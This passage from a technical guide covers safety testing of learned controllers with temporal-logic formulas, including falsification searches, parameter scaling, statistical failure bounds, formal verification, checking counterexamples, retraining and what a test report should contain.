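| Water tank, learned | 30% | 0.30 |

The classical controllers had larger safe regions in the first three systems, by a very large margin in cruise control. The learned controller did better in the water tank, where its nearest violation was five times as far away as the classical controller's. In Lunar Lander, the classical controller was safe in more of the range, but both controllers could fail after a very small change.

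Zhang and colleagues also divided each range into a 20 × 20 grid and mapped the lowest robustness value in every cell. The value often declined smoothly from safe to unsafe settings for classical controllers but dropped more abruptly for learned ones. The learned water-tank controller's value went suddenly from positive to negative at a particular inflow rate, and the learned cart-pole controller's map had local fluctuations. If a controller degrades smoothly, a tester can try a few settings and interpolate between them, but a learned controller may need a much denser set of tests.

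The comparison was not the study's main aim, and it covers only one learned controller per system. Training with a different random seed might have produced a more or less tolerant controller. The distances also aren't comparable across systems, because each system has its own parameters and ranges.

### Choosing parameters and ranges

The parameters should be quantities that vary in practice and that the simulator models well enough to change. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers changes to the system itself (a heavier pole), its surroundings (wind), its actuators (a stronger push) and its sensors. Measurements can narrow the list. When Shi and colleagues tested the four-legged robot, they left out joint-angle errors because modern sensors make them negligible. They kept errors in the robot's estimate of its orientation, which peaked at almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor.

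They used that measurement to set the range at 3 degrees either way. A controller that had worked in real underground tunnels fell over in simulation when an attacker combined orientation errors of this size with misleading speed commands. The same attack destabilised the real robot, but it failed both in simulation and on the robot when scaled down to 2 degrees. Real errors reach nearly 3 degrees, so this controller has no margin. The result at 2 degrees is weaker evidence, because an attack trained for 2 degrees might have succeeded.

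Tests should also vary parameters together, because varying one at a time can miss failures. Within the chosen limits, orientation errors, misleading commands and forces on the feet did not topple the robot individually, but any two of them together did.

A range borrowed from another study may not suit a tolerance test. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) multiplies a simulated robot's body mass by 1.2 to 1.6 and its motor strength by 0.4 to 0.9. Those ranges suit a study of fault recovery, but in a tolerance test they would exclude the small changes that the tester is looking for, such as a 10 percent increase in mass. The range should include the nominal setting and all values close to it.

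The tester should fix the range of changes in advance, as with the limits in the formula. *CAPABLE* (2026), a study of robot arms with faulty joints, chose its levels of friction, damping and lost power from pilot runs on some joints. It then tested on a joint whose results had not influenced that choice.

### How the scale changes which deviation is smallest

Like margins in different units, changes in different parameters need a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which violation counts as nearest. These are the two CarRun settings again, measured in three ways:

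| Each change measured as | Distance of A | Distance of B | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw number | 3.44 | 4.86 | A |
| A share of the nominal value | 0.250 | 0.265 | A |
| A share of the parameter's range | 0.190 | 0.184 | B |

The steering multiplier accounts for almost all of the raw distance because its values are larger. The published distances in the last row are consistent with ranges about 30 wide for steering and 0.6 wide for speed. Widening a range shrinks every distance along it even when the controller stays the same, so a figure such as 0.020 for Lunar Lander is hard to interpret without the ranges. A test report should also give the nearest violation in physical units.

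A logarithmic scale suits quantities whose effect depends on ratios. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) uses one for friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.2 and object masses from 0.05 to 2 kg when testing robot arms. If the nominal friction is 0.5, a fall to 0.1 is a smaller change on a linear scale than a rise to 1.0 (0.35 of the range against 0.43). On a logarithmic scale the fall is larger (0.51 against 0.22), because it divides friction by five while the rise only doubles it.

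If the tester knows how much each parameter varies in practice, dividing each change by the parameter's standard deviation is better still. Suppose the push is nominally 10 newtons with a standard deviation of 1 newton, and the pole's mass is nominally 0.1 kg with a standard deviation of 0.01 kg. A push of 8 newtons is then 2 standard deviations from nominal, and a 0.13 kg pole is 3. If both quantities follow independent normal distributions, the weaker push is about 12 times as likely as the heavier pole. Dividing by ranges of 10 newtons and 0.45 kg would instead put the push at 0.20 and the pole at 0.07, so the less likely change would rank as nearer. Nearer violations are therefore more likely only if the scale reflects how likely the changes are.

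A distance that scales each parameter separately can't account for changes that cancel out, whatever scaling is used. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing cart-pole's mass and force together can give a large distance even though the system behaves much as before. If the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the force all double, the motion stays exactly the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the systems' behaviour instead, for example with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

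### Unsafe pockets nearer the nominal setting

A search may miss the nearest violation, so the distance to the nearest one it finds is an upper limit on how much change the controller tolerates. That distance is easy to misread as a guarantee. In the earlier example, where pushes between 11.2 and 11.4 newtons are unsafe, a search in steps of half a newton would miss that band and classify every push from 7 to 14 newtons as safe. The real limit on the upper side is a change of 1.2 newtons.

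The 2023 results suggest that this happens in practice. CMA-ES is meant to move toward the nearest violation, but random sampling found a nearer one for both cart-pole controllers and for the classical lander. For the classical cart-pole controller, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a flat safe region with a sudden drop at its edge, which gives the search no slope to follow. When they varied four parameters of the same system, one CMA-ES run found no violations in 100 settings and another found 48.

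On the lander, the nearest violation of the classical controller was at 0.03 when two parameters varied. With three, the searches tried 600 settings and found no violation nearer than 0.10. Adding a third parameter cannot remove a violation, because leaving it at its nominal value reproduces the two-parameter test. So if the ranges stayed the same, the violation at 0.03 still existed, and a tester who saw only the three-parameter results would have overestimated the tolerance by a factor of three.

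After finding a violation at distance d, the tester should use a second simulation budget to test settings closer than d. Suppose d is 0.25 with two parameters, and 300 random settings inside that circle all pass. The tester can then be 95 percent confident that violations fill no more than about 1 percent of the circle. A single round pocket of that size would have a radius of 0.025. With four parameters, a pocket filling 1 percent of the volume would have a radius of 0.08, nearly a third of d. At 100 simulations per setting, this check takes 30,000 simulations, and it will miss any violations that the inner search fails to find.

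In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) make this kind of statistical statement their main result. They measure a controller by the size of the region of starting states from which it stays safe under random disturbances. They start with a small ellipsoidal region and enlarge it in stages, retraining the controller whenever sampling finds a violation. At the end, they conclude with a chosen confidence that the probability of a violation, or of a return below a stated minimum, is at most ε.

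Their final cart-pole region had 6.14 times the volume of one certified mathematically. If the growth was even across cart-pole's four state variables, the region is about 57 percent wider in each. Volume doesn't replace the distance to the nearest violation, because a region can grow in one direction while the nearest failure stays where it was. Their certificate also doesn't guarantee that every point in the region is free of failures. A region that passes may still contain a small pocket of them, as long as random draws rarely land in it.

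## Reading the result and acting on it

Suppose a tester runs a cart-pole controller 299 times and every run satisfies the formula. How much this proves depends mostly on how the tester chose the conditions.

### What clean random runs support

Let p be the probability that a run fails when its conditions come from a fixed distribution, such as pushes spread evenly between 8 and 12 newtons. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were above some value ε, this would be below (1 − ε)^N. A tester who sees N clean runs can therefore state

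failure probability ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N

For ε = 0.01 and N = 299, 0.99^299 is 0.0495, so the confidence is just over 95 percent. Stronger claims need many more runs:

| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Fails at most 5% of the time | 59 |
| At most 1% | 299 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 |
| At most 0.01% | 29,956 |

A quick approximation is 3/ε. Even a 1 percent failure rate is not low, because with 10-second runs it allows one fall in about every 17 minutes of operation.

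A tester who wants to allow one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim, and has to decide this before testing. Stopping at 299 runs if none fail but continuing to 473 if one does gives a bad controller two chances to pass. Retraining until a version passes has the same flaw. If ten successive versions each fail just over 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one completes 299 runs without a failure is about 40 percent. Requiring 99.5 percent confidence for each version, which takes 528 runs without a failure, brings the overall risk back to 5 percent.

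*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) applies the same argument to the lowest robustness value in N runs. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new run scores at least that value with probability 1 − ε or more. In the paper's test, a robot had to reach a goal and turn aside in a prescribed direction whenever a moving obstacle came too close. The learned controller's lowest value in 50 runs was 0.221, so with ε = 0.05 there is 92.3 percent confidence that a new run scores at least 0.221 with probability 0.95 or more.

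Krasowski and colleagues score every violating run −1 and every other run by how quickly it reaches the goal. The lowest score, 0.221, therefore shows that all 50 simulated runs passed, but it doesn't measure their safety margin. One run on physical robots scored 0.114, which is a pass but lower than any simulated run. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the simulator and allows up to 5 percent of runs to score below 0.221.

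### Why the bound fails for a guided search

The derivation multiplies N equal factors, which is valid only if every run has the same chance p of failing, whatever happened in the others. In a guided search, the results of the first 49 runs determine the conditions of the 50th, so its chance of failing is no longer p.

Suppose failures fill 2 percent of the range, all with heavy poles. At least one of 299 random runs would find a failure with a probability of 99.8 percent. A guided search might spend most of its 299 runs on light poles where the controller is slightly weak, and find no failures. With N = 299, the formula would give the same 95 percent for both. A good search can also provide stronger evidence than random runs because it targets likely failures, but the formula doesn't account for that either. The certificate of Ghosh and colleagues does cover a guided search, but only if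 the predicates vary smoothly within a known bound.

The simplest solution is to budget runs separately for the search and the bound. The tester searches first, then freezes the controller, draws 299 new random runs and calculates the bound from these alone.

### Why it fails outside the distribution

The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. If pushes are drawn uniformly from 8 to 12 newtons, a controller that fails whenever the push is below 8.02 newtons fails in 0.5 percent of runs. The claim "fails at most 1 percent of the time" is then true, and there is a 22 percent chance that 299 runs will all pass. But the same controller will fail every time on a machine whose battery keeps the push at 8 newtons.

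If no condition is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most kε. When k is 5, for example, the 1 percent becomes 5 percent. No k is large enough for conditions that the test never draws, such as a push of 7 newtons, so the runs support no claim about them.

### What a proof can add

A proof needs no confidence level because it covers every condition in a stated set. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues separate proofs about single decisions from proofs about whole runs.

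Proofs about single decisions are the more mature kind. For example, when an obstacle is directly ahead of a robot, the tool has to show that no sensor reading within the noise bound makes the controller choose "forward". The tools that scale best compute bounds on the network's outputs for a whole region of inputs at once. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool splits the region and tries again, which can take exponentially many splits in the worst case. These tools need no model of the controller's environment, but they can't prove where a sequence of decisions leads.

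Other tools map the inputs for which a controller chooses an unsafe action, which helps an engineer decide where to collect more training data. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one covered about 90 percent of the unsafe region in under a second. For a Lunar Lander controller, the approximate methods covered about three quarters of the unsafe region. Because approximate maps can miss unsafe inputs, they can't certify that the inputs outside the mapped region are safe.

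Proofs about whole runs also need a model of the physics. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents such proofs for controllers with memory, which carry internal values from one step to the next. To prove an "always" formula, its tool looks for an invariant, a set of states that contains the start and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set satisfies the limits, the controller satisfies them forever. A simulation can't show this because it has to stop at some point.

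For a cart-pole controller with two memory layers of 16 units each, the proofs took between 5 and 12 seconds. For a controller with one layer of 32 units, two of four checks hit the 10,000-second time limit and another took 7,571 seconds. The ship controllers of Müller and colleagues are larger, with two layers of 128 units and a further memory layer of 128. The cart-pole proofs also cover only one starting position, with the cart at the centre and the pole vertical, and use a piecewise-linear approximation of the equations of motion. No algorithm can settle every formula without a time limit, so the tool must sometimes return "unknown".

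A verifier can also report failures that don't exist. Marzari and colleagues explain that most methods overestimate which memory states a controller can be in, so they may return a counterexample that starts from a memory state no real history could produce. A verifier's counterexample therefore needs checking in the simulator, just as one from a search does.

### Checking a counterexample

Retraining takes a lot of time and compute, so the tester should first find out whether the failure is real, starting with the checks that take the least effort. One example is the run from the first section, in which a 0.4 kg pole fell with a push of 8 newtons.

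Replaying a test with the same starting state, parameters and seeds should give the same robustness value. If it doesn't, some source of randomness was not recorded, often the controller itself. Many controllers sample actions from a learned distribution during training. Wang and colleagues turn this sampling off for testing, which makes runs repeatable. If the deployed controller will keep its randomness, the tester should replay the conditions 100 times and report how often the controller fails.

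**Check that it is physically possible.** If the machine never carries a pole heavier than 0.2 kg, the range was wrong, not the controller. The task also has to be solvable. In their driving tests, Wang and colleagues never start the car closer to the one ahead than

(v² − u²) / (2 × 10) + 0.3v

where v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, 10 m/s² is the hardest braking and 0.3 seconds is the reaction delay. At 30 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s, this comes to 25 + 9 = 34 m. If a search started the cars 20 m apart and the one in front braked hard, the collision would show nothing about the controller. For the same reason, Müller and colleagues make the other ship obey its own traffic rules, so that it can't cause a violation by breaking them.

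The tester should recompute the formula's value by hand at the moment of failure, looking for wrong units, a missing sign or a window that runs past the end of the recording. An error in the formula can also leave failures undetected. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) tests a car in a video game against the rule that it must not accelerate during a sharp turn until the turn has levelled out. The printed formula applies when the turning rate, not its absolute value, is above 1. If turns in the other direction have negative rates, a turn at −2 never triggers the rule. The paper's formula for a wheeled robot does include the absolute value. Replaying one left turn and one right turn would show whether the car's rule applies in both directions.

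In *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) prove that a pass in a simulator carries over to the real machine, with a given probability, if the margin is large enough. They apply the result to a Segway that has to avoid obstacles. Suppose that, with probability 1 − λ, the real and simulated states never differ by more than e, and that the robustness value changes by at most L per unit of difference. If the lowest simulated value over all conditions is at least L × e, the real system satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − λ. The theorem covers formulas that require a condition to hold always or eventually. It also requires the true lowest value, which a search may not have found.

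A simulated breach is convincing only if it is larger than the possible error, as with the gap between training and test limits. For a distance, L is 1, so if e is 5 cm, the possible error is also 5 cm. A breach of 12 cm is then convincing, but a breach or a pass by 2 cm is inconclusive.

The tester can check whether a failure is isolated by changing the conditions slightly, for example by drawing 100 settings within 0.02 kg and 0.2 newtons of it. If 90 of them fail, the failure belongs to a region that the real machine could easily enter. If only the original fails, it may be an artefact of the simulator's arithmetic. Halving the simulation time step while keeping the controller's unchanged can reveal this. An isolated failure that persists at the smaller step still counts, though it is rarer than one in a failing region.

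Resetting each parameter to its normal value in turn helps to find the cause. If the 0.4 kg pole still falls when the push is restored to the full 10 newtons, but a 0.1 kg pole stays up with a push of 8 newtons, the problem is the mass.

Retraining is one of several responses. If the controller fails only with a worn battery, switching the machine off below 9 newtons may be easier and more reliable than retraining. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard that takes over when the learned controller outputs an action that breaks the rules.

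### Training on counterexamples

Wang and colleagues put the search inside the training loop:

1. Train the controller on ordinary traffic for 200,000 steps. Starting the search earlier slowed learning.
2. Treat the controller and simulator as a black box, and use the cross-entropy method to find behaviour of the car ahead that leads to a collision or makes the controlled car reverse.
3. Collect ten such cases, each with a starting position, a starting speed and an acceleration curve.
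4. Continue training on cases picked at random from these.
5. Search again every ten training iterations, because the controller has changed.

They trained a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise controller this way. For comparison, they trained some controllers without an adversary and others against a second learned controller, whose reward was the negative of the first one's. Each method produced ten controllers from different random seeds. The tests used 28,037 scenarios based on recorded German motorway traffic that was not used in training, and as many in which the car ahead accelerated at random. These are the average collision rates:

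| System and test scenarios | No adversary | Learned adversary | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, recorded traffic | 4.59% | 2.70% | 0.015% |
| Braking, random | 6.05% | 3.59% | 0.025% |
| Cruise control, recorded traffic | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Cruise control, random | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0 |

On recorded traffic, the braking assistant's collisions fell from about 1,290 per controller to about four. By the bound above, a controller with no collisions in 28,037 random scenarios has a collision probability of at most about 0.011 percent in scenarios of that kind.

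Wang and colleagues think that falsification did better because an adversary trained on reward looks for low reward, not for danger. This explanation fits cruise control, where the reward also penalises driving too slowly, but not the braking assistant. The braking assistant's reward is −1 for a collision or reversing and 0 otherwise, so low reward and danger are the same thing. Falsification more likely did better there because the reward is 0 for both a near miss and a wide gap, whereas the robustness value differs between them. The comparison also gives every method the same number of training steps but doesn't count the simulations used by the search.

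The test scenarios didn't come from a search, so the gains can't come from training on the test scenarios. But the results don't show whether a new search would still find collisions. Wang and colleagues left scenarios found by search out of the evaluation because a controller is bound to score badly in them. Since they set the starting gap to keep scenarios solvable, including them would have made the test harder but still fair.

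### What retraining can break

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta did search again after retraining. Their method leaves most of the controller alone. For each failed run, it finds the first state at which the controller's choice breaks a safety condition, and trains a small second controller from the states just before it. It then nudges the original controller towards the second one's actions at those points. The table gives the number of failures that a search with 200 simulations found in the original controller and in four alternatives:

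| Training | Cart-pole | Pendulum | Two-legged walker | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 174 | 80 | 41 | 41 |
| From scratch, with a safety penalty | 179 | 89 | 45 | 42 |
| From scratch, on counterexamples only | 52 | 102 | 145 | 18 |
| From scratch, on ordinary runs and counterexamples | 0 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Local repair of the original | 0 | 89 | 0 | 0 |

Training on counterexamples alone more than tripled the walker's failures, because the new controller never learned what the old one did well in ordinary conditions. Mixing in ordinary runs avoided this but took far more training. For cart-pole, it took 1 million steps, compared with 230,000 for the local repair, including those used to train its second controller.

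Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that the search found no failures in the locally repaired controllers, but their table lists 89 for the pendulum. The controller trained with a penalty has the same number, so the 89 may be a copying error. The zeros come from searching the same parameters with the same method that produced the training failures. They show that this search no longer finds failures, but they don't show that failures are rare, and the bound for random runs doesn't apply to them. The method also can't handle formulas with temporal operators.

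Retraining can reduce performance too, as the ship experiments show. In every training iteration, Müller and colleagues created 16 new encounters, spending up to 320 simulations on each to find one in which the ship broke the rules. They kept the latest 1,024 encounters in a pool and trained on random draws from it. They did this with three search methods and compared the results with a controller trained on random encounters, using ten seeds for each. These are the results on 10,000 random encounters:

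| | Trained on random encounters | Trained with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Compliance when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Compliance over all runs | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Ship reached its goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

Training with falsification halved the share of violations when a rule applied. But the ships trained this way got into more encounters where a rule applied, so the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3 percent to about 3.5 percent. They also reached their goal far less often. A shipping company might not want that tradeoff, and a report that gave only the second row would leave it out.

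Müller and colleagues also tested on 10,000 encounters from the training pools of the falsification-trained controllers. Compliance when a rule applied was 35.9 percent for the controller trained on random encounters and at least 71.7 percent for the others. This gap exaggerates the benefit of falsification training, because the falsification-trained controllers had trained on encounters from the same source. The smaller gap in the table is better evidence, because those controllers complied more often even on random encounters, which favour the controller trained on encounters generated the same way.

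### Fewer failures, but just as bad

In Sakano and colleagues' method, someone acting as a regulator scores 100 runs against each formula without seeing inside the controller. A designer then changes the reward and retrains the controller, rather than training it on the failed runs themselves. The table shows the results for three rules in the racing game *Mario Kart* and three for a small simulated wheeled robot. The worst violation is the lowest robustness value in the 100 runs.

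| Rule | Passed before | Passed after | Worst violation before | Worst violation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: keep below the speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Racing: return to the track in time | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Racing: wait before accelerating | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
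| Robot: don't linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

The pass rate rose for every rule, by 39.5 percentage points on average. (Sakano and colleagues report 43.8, apparently because they counted the gain for sharp turns as 53 points instead of 27.) But the worst violation stayed the same for three rules, and for the acceleration rule, the average violation among failed runs worsened from −1.56 to −2.13.

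The experiment shows that feedback from formulas can direct a designer's attention, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new reward. The robot's first controller was deliberately under-trained, with only 500 episodes. The second was trained for a few hundred more, and no controller received that extra training with the old reward. In the racing game, every run used the same track and goal, and only the controller's randomness varied, so the 99 percent figure doesn't extend to other conditions.

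### Testing the retrained controller

These studies suggest testing a retrained controller on three sets of runs and reporting the results separately. The controller should now pass the stored counterexamples, but this is weak evidence because it was trained on them. New random runs from the original distribution support the bound and show whether the controller has become worse at ordinary driving or balancing. A new search, with different seeds and preferably a different algorithm, can find failures that the retraining introduced or the first search missed.

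All of these results should appear alongside the return or goal-reaching rate and the share of runs in which each rule applied. Otherwise a controller could appear to have improved when its ship never reaches the goal or never meets another ship.

### What a test report must state

Another tester should be able to repeat the test from the report, and a reader should be able to tell how hard the test was. Müller and colleagues set a good example with a table of their rule parameters, the ranges of the starting positions and speeds, and the search budget. This is an invented report for a cart-pole controller on a track with a stop at 1.3 m:

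| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller and simulator | Version 3, frozen before testing; simulator version and time step |
| Formula | □[0,10] ( \|position\| < 1.2 ), in metres and seconds; a value of 0 counts as a failure |
| Limits | 1.0 m in training, 1.2 m in the test, both fixed before the first test run |
| Conditions varied | Push 8–12 newtons, pole 0.05–0.2 kg, drawn evenly; standard starting states |
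| Conditions not varied | Sensor delay, friction, slope of the track |
| Random runs | 299, seeds 1–299, no failures: at most 1% at 95% confidence |
| Search | CMA-ES, ten seeds, 1,000 simulations each: 14 failures |
| Failures by margin | Nine by less than 5 cm, four by 5 to 10 cm, one by more than 10 cm |
| Failures set aside | None |

The date the limits were set shows that the tester didn't choose them to fit the results. The search budget matters because "no failures found" is a much weaker result after 50 simulations than after 10,000. Random seeds let others replay the failures and check whether the result depended on one lucky search. If the tester set any failures aside as impossible or as simulator errors, the report should list them with the reasons.

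The random runs and the search are consistent, because failures can be rare enough that 299 random runs miss them and still be easy for a search to find. The margins show how serious the failures are. Thirteen of the carts stopped short of the end of the track, but the other hit the stop, and the engineer will want to know its pole mass and push first.
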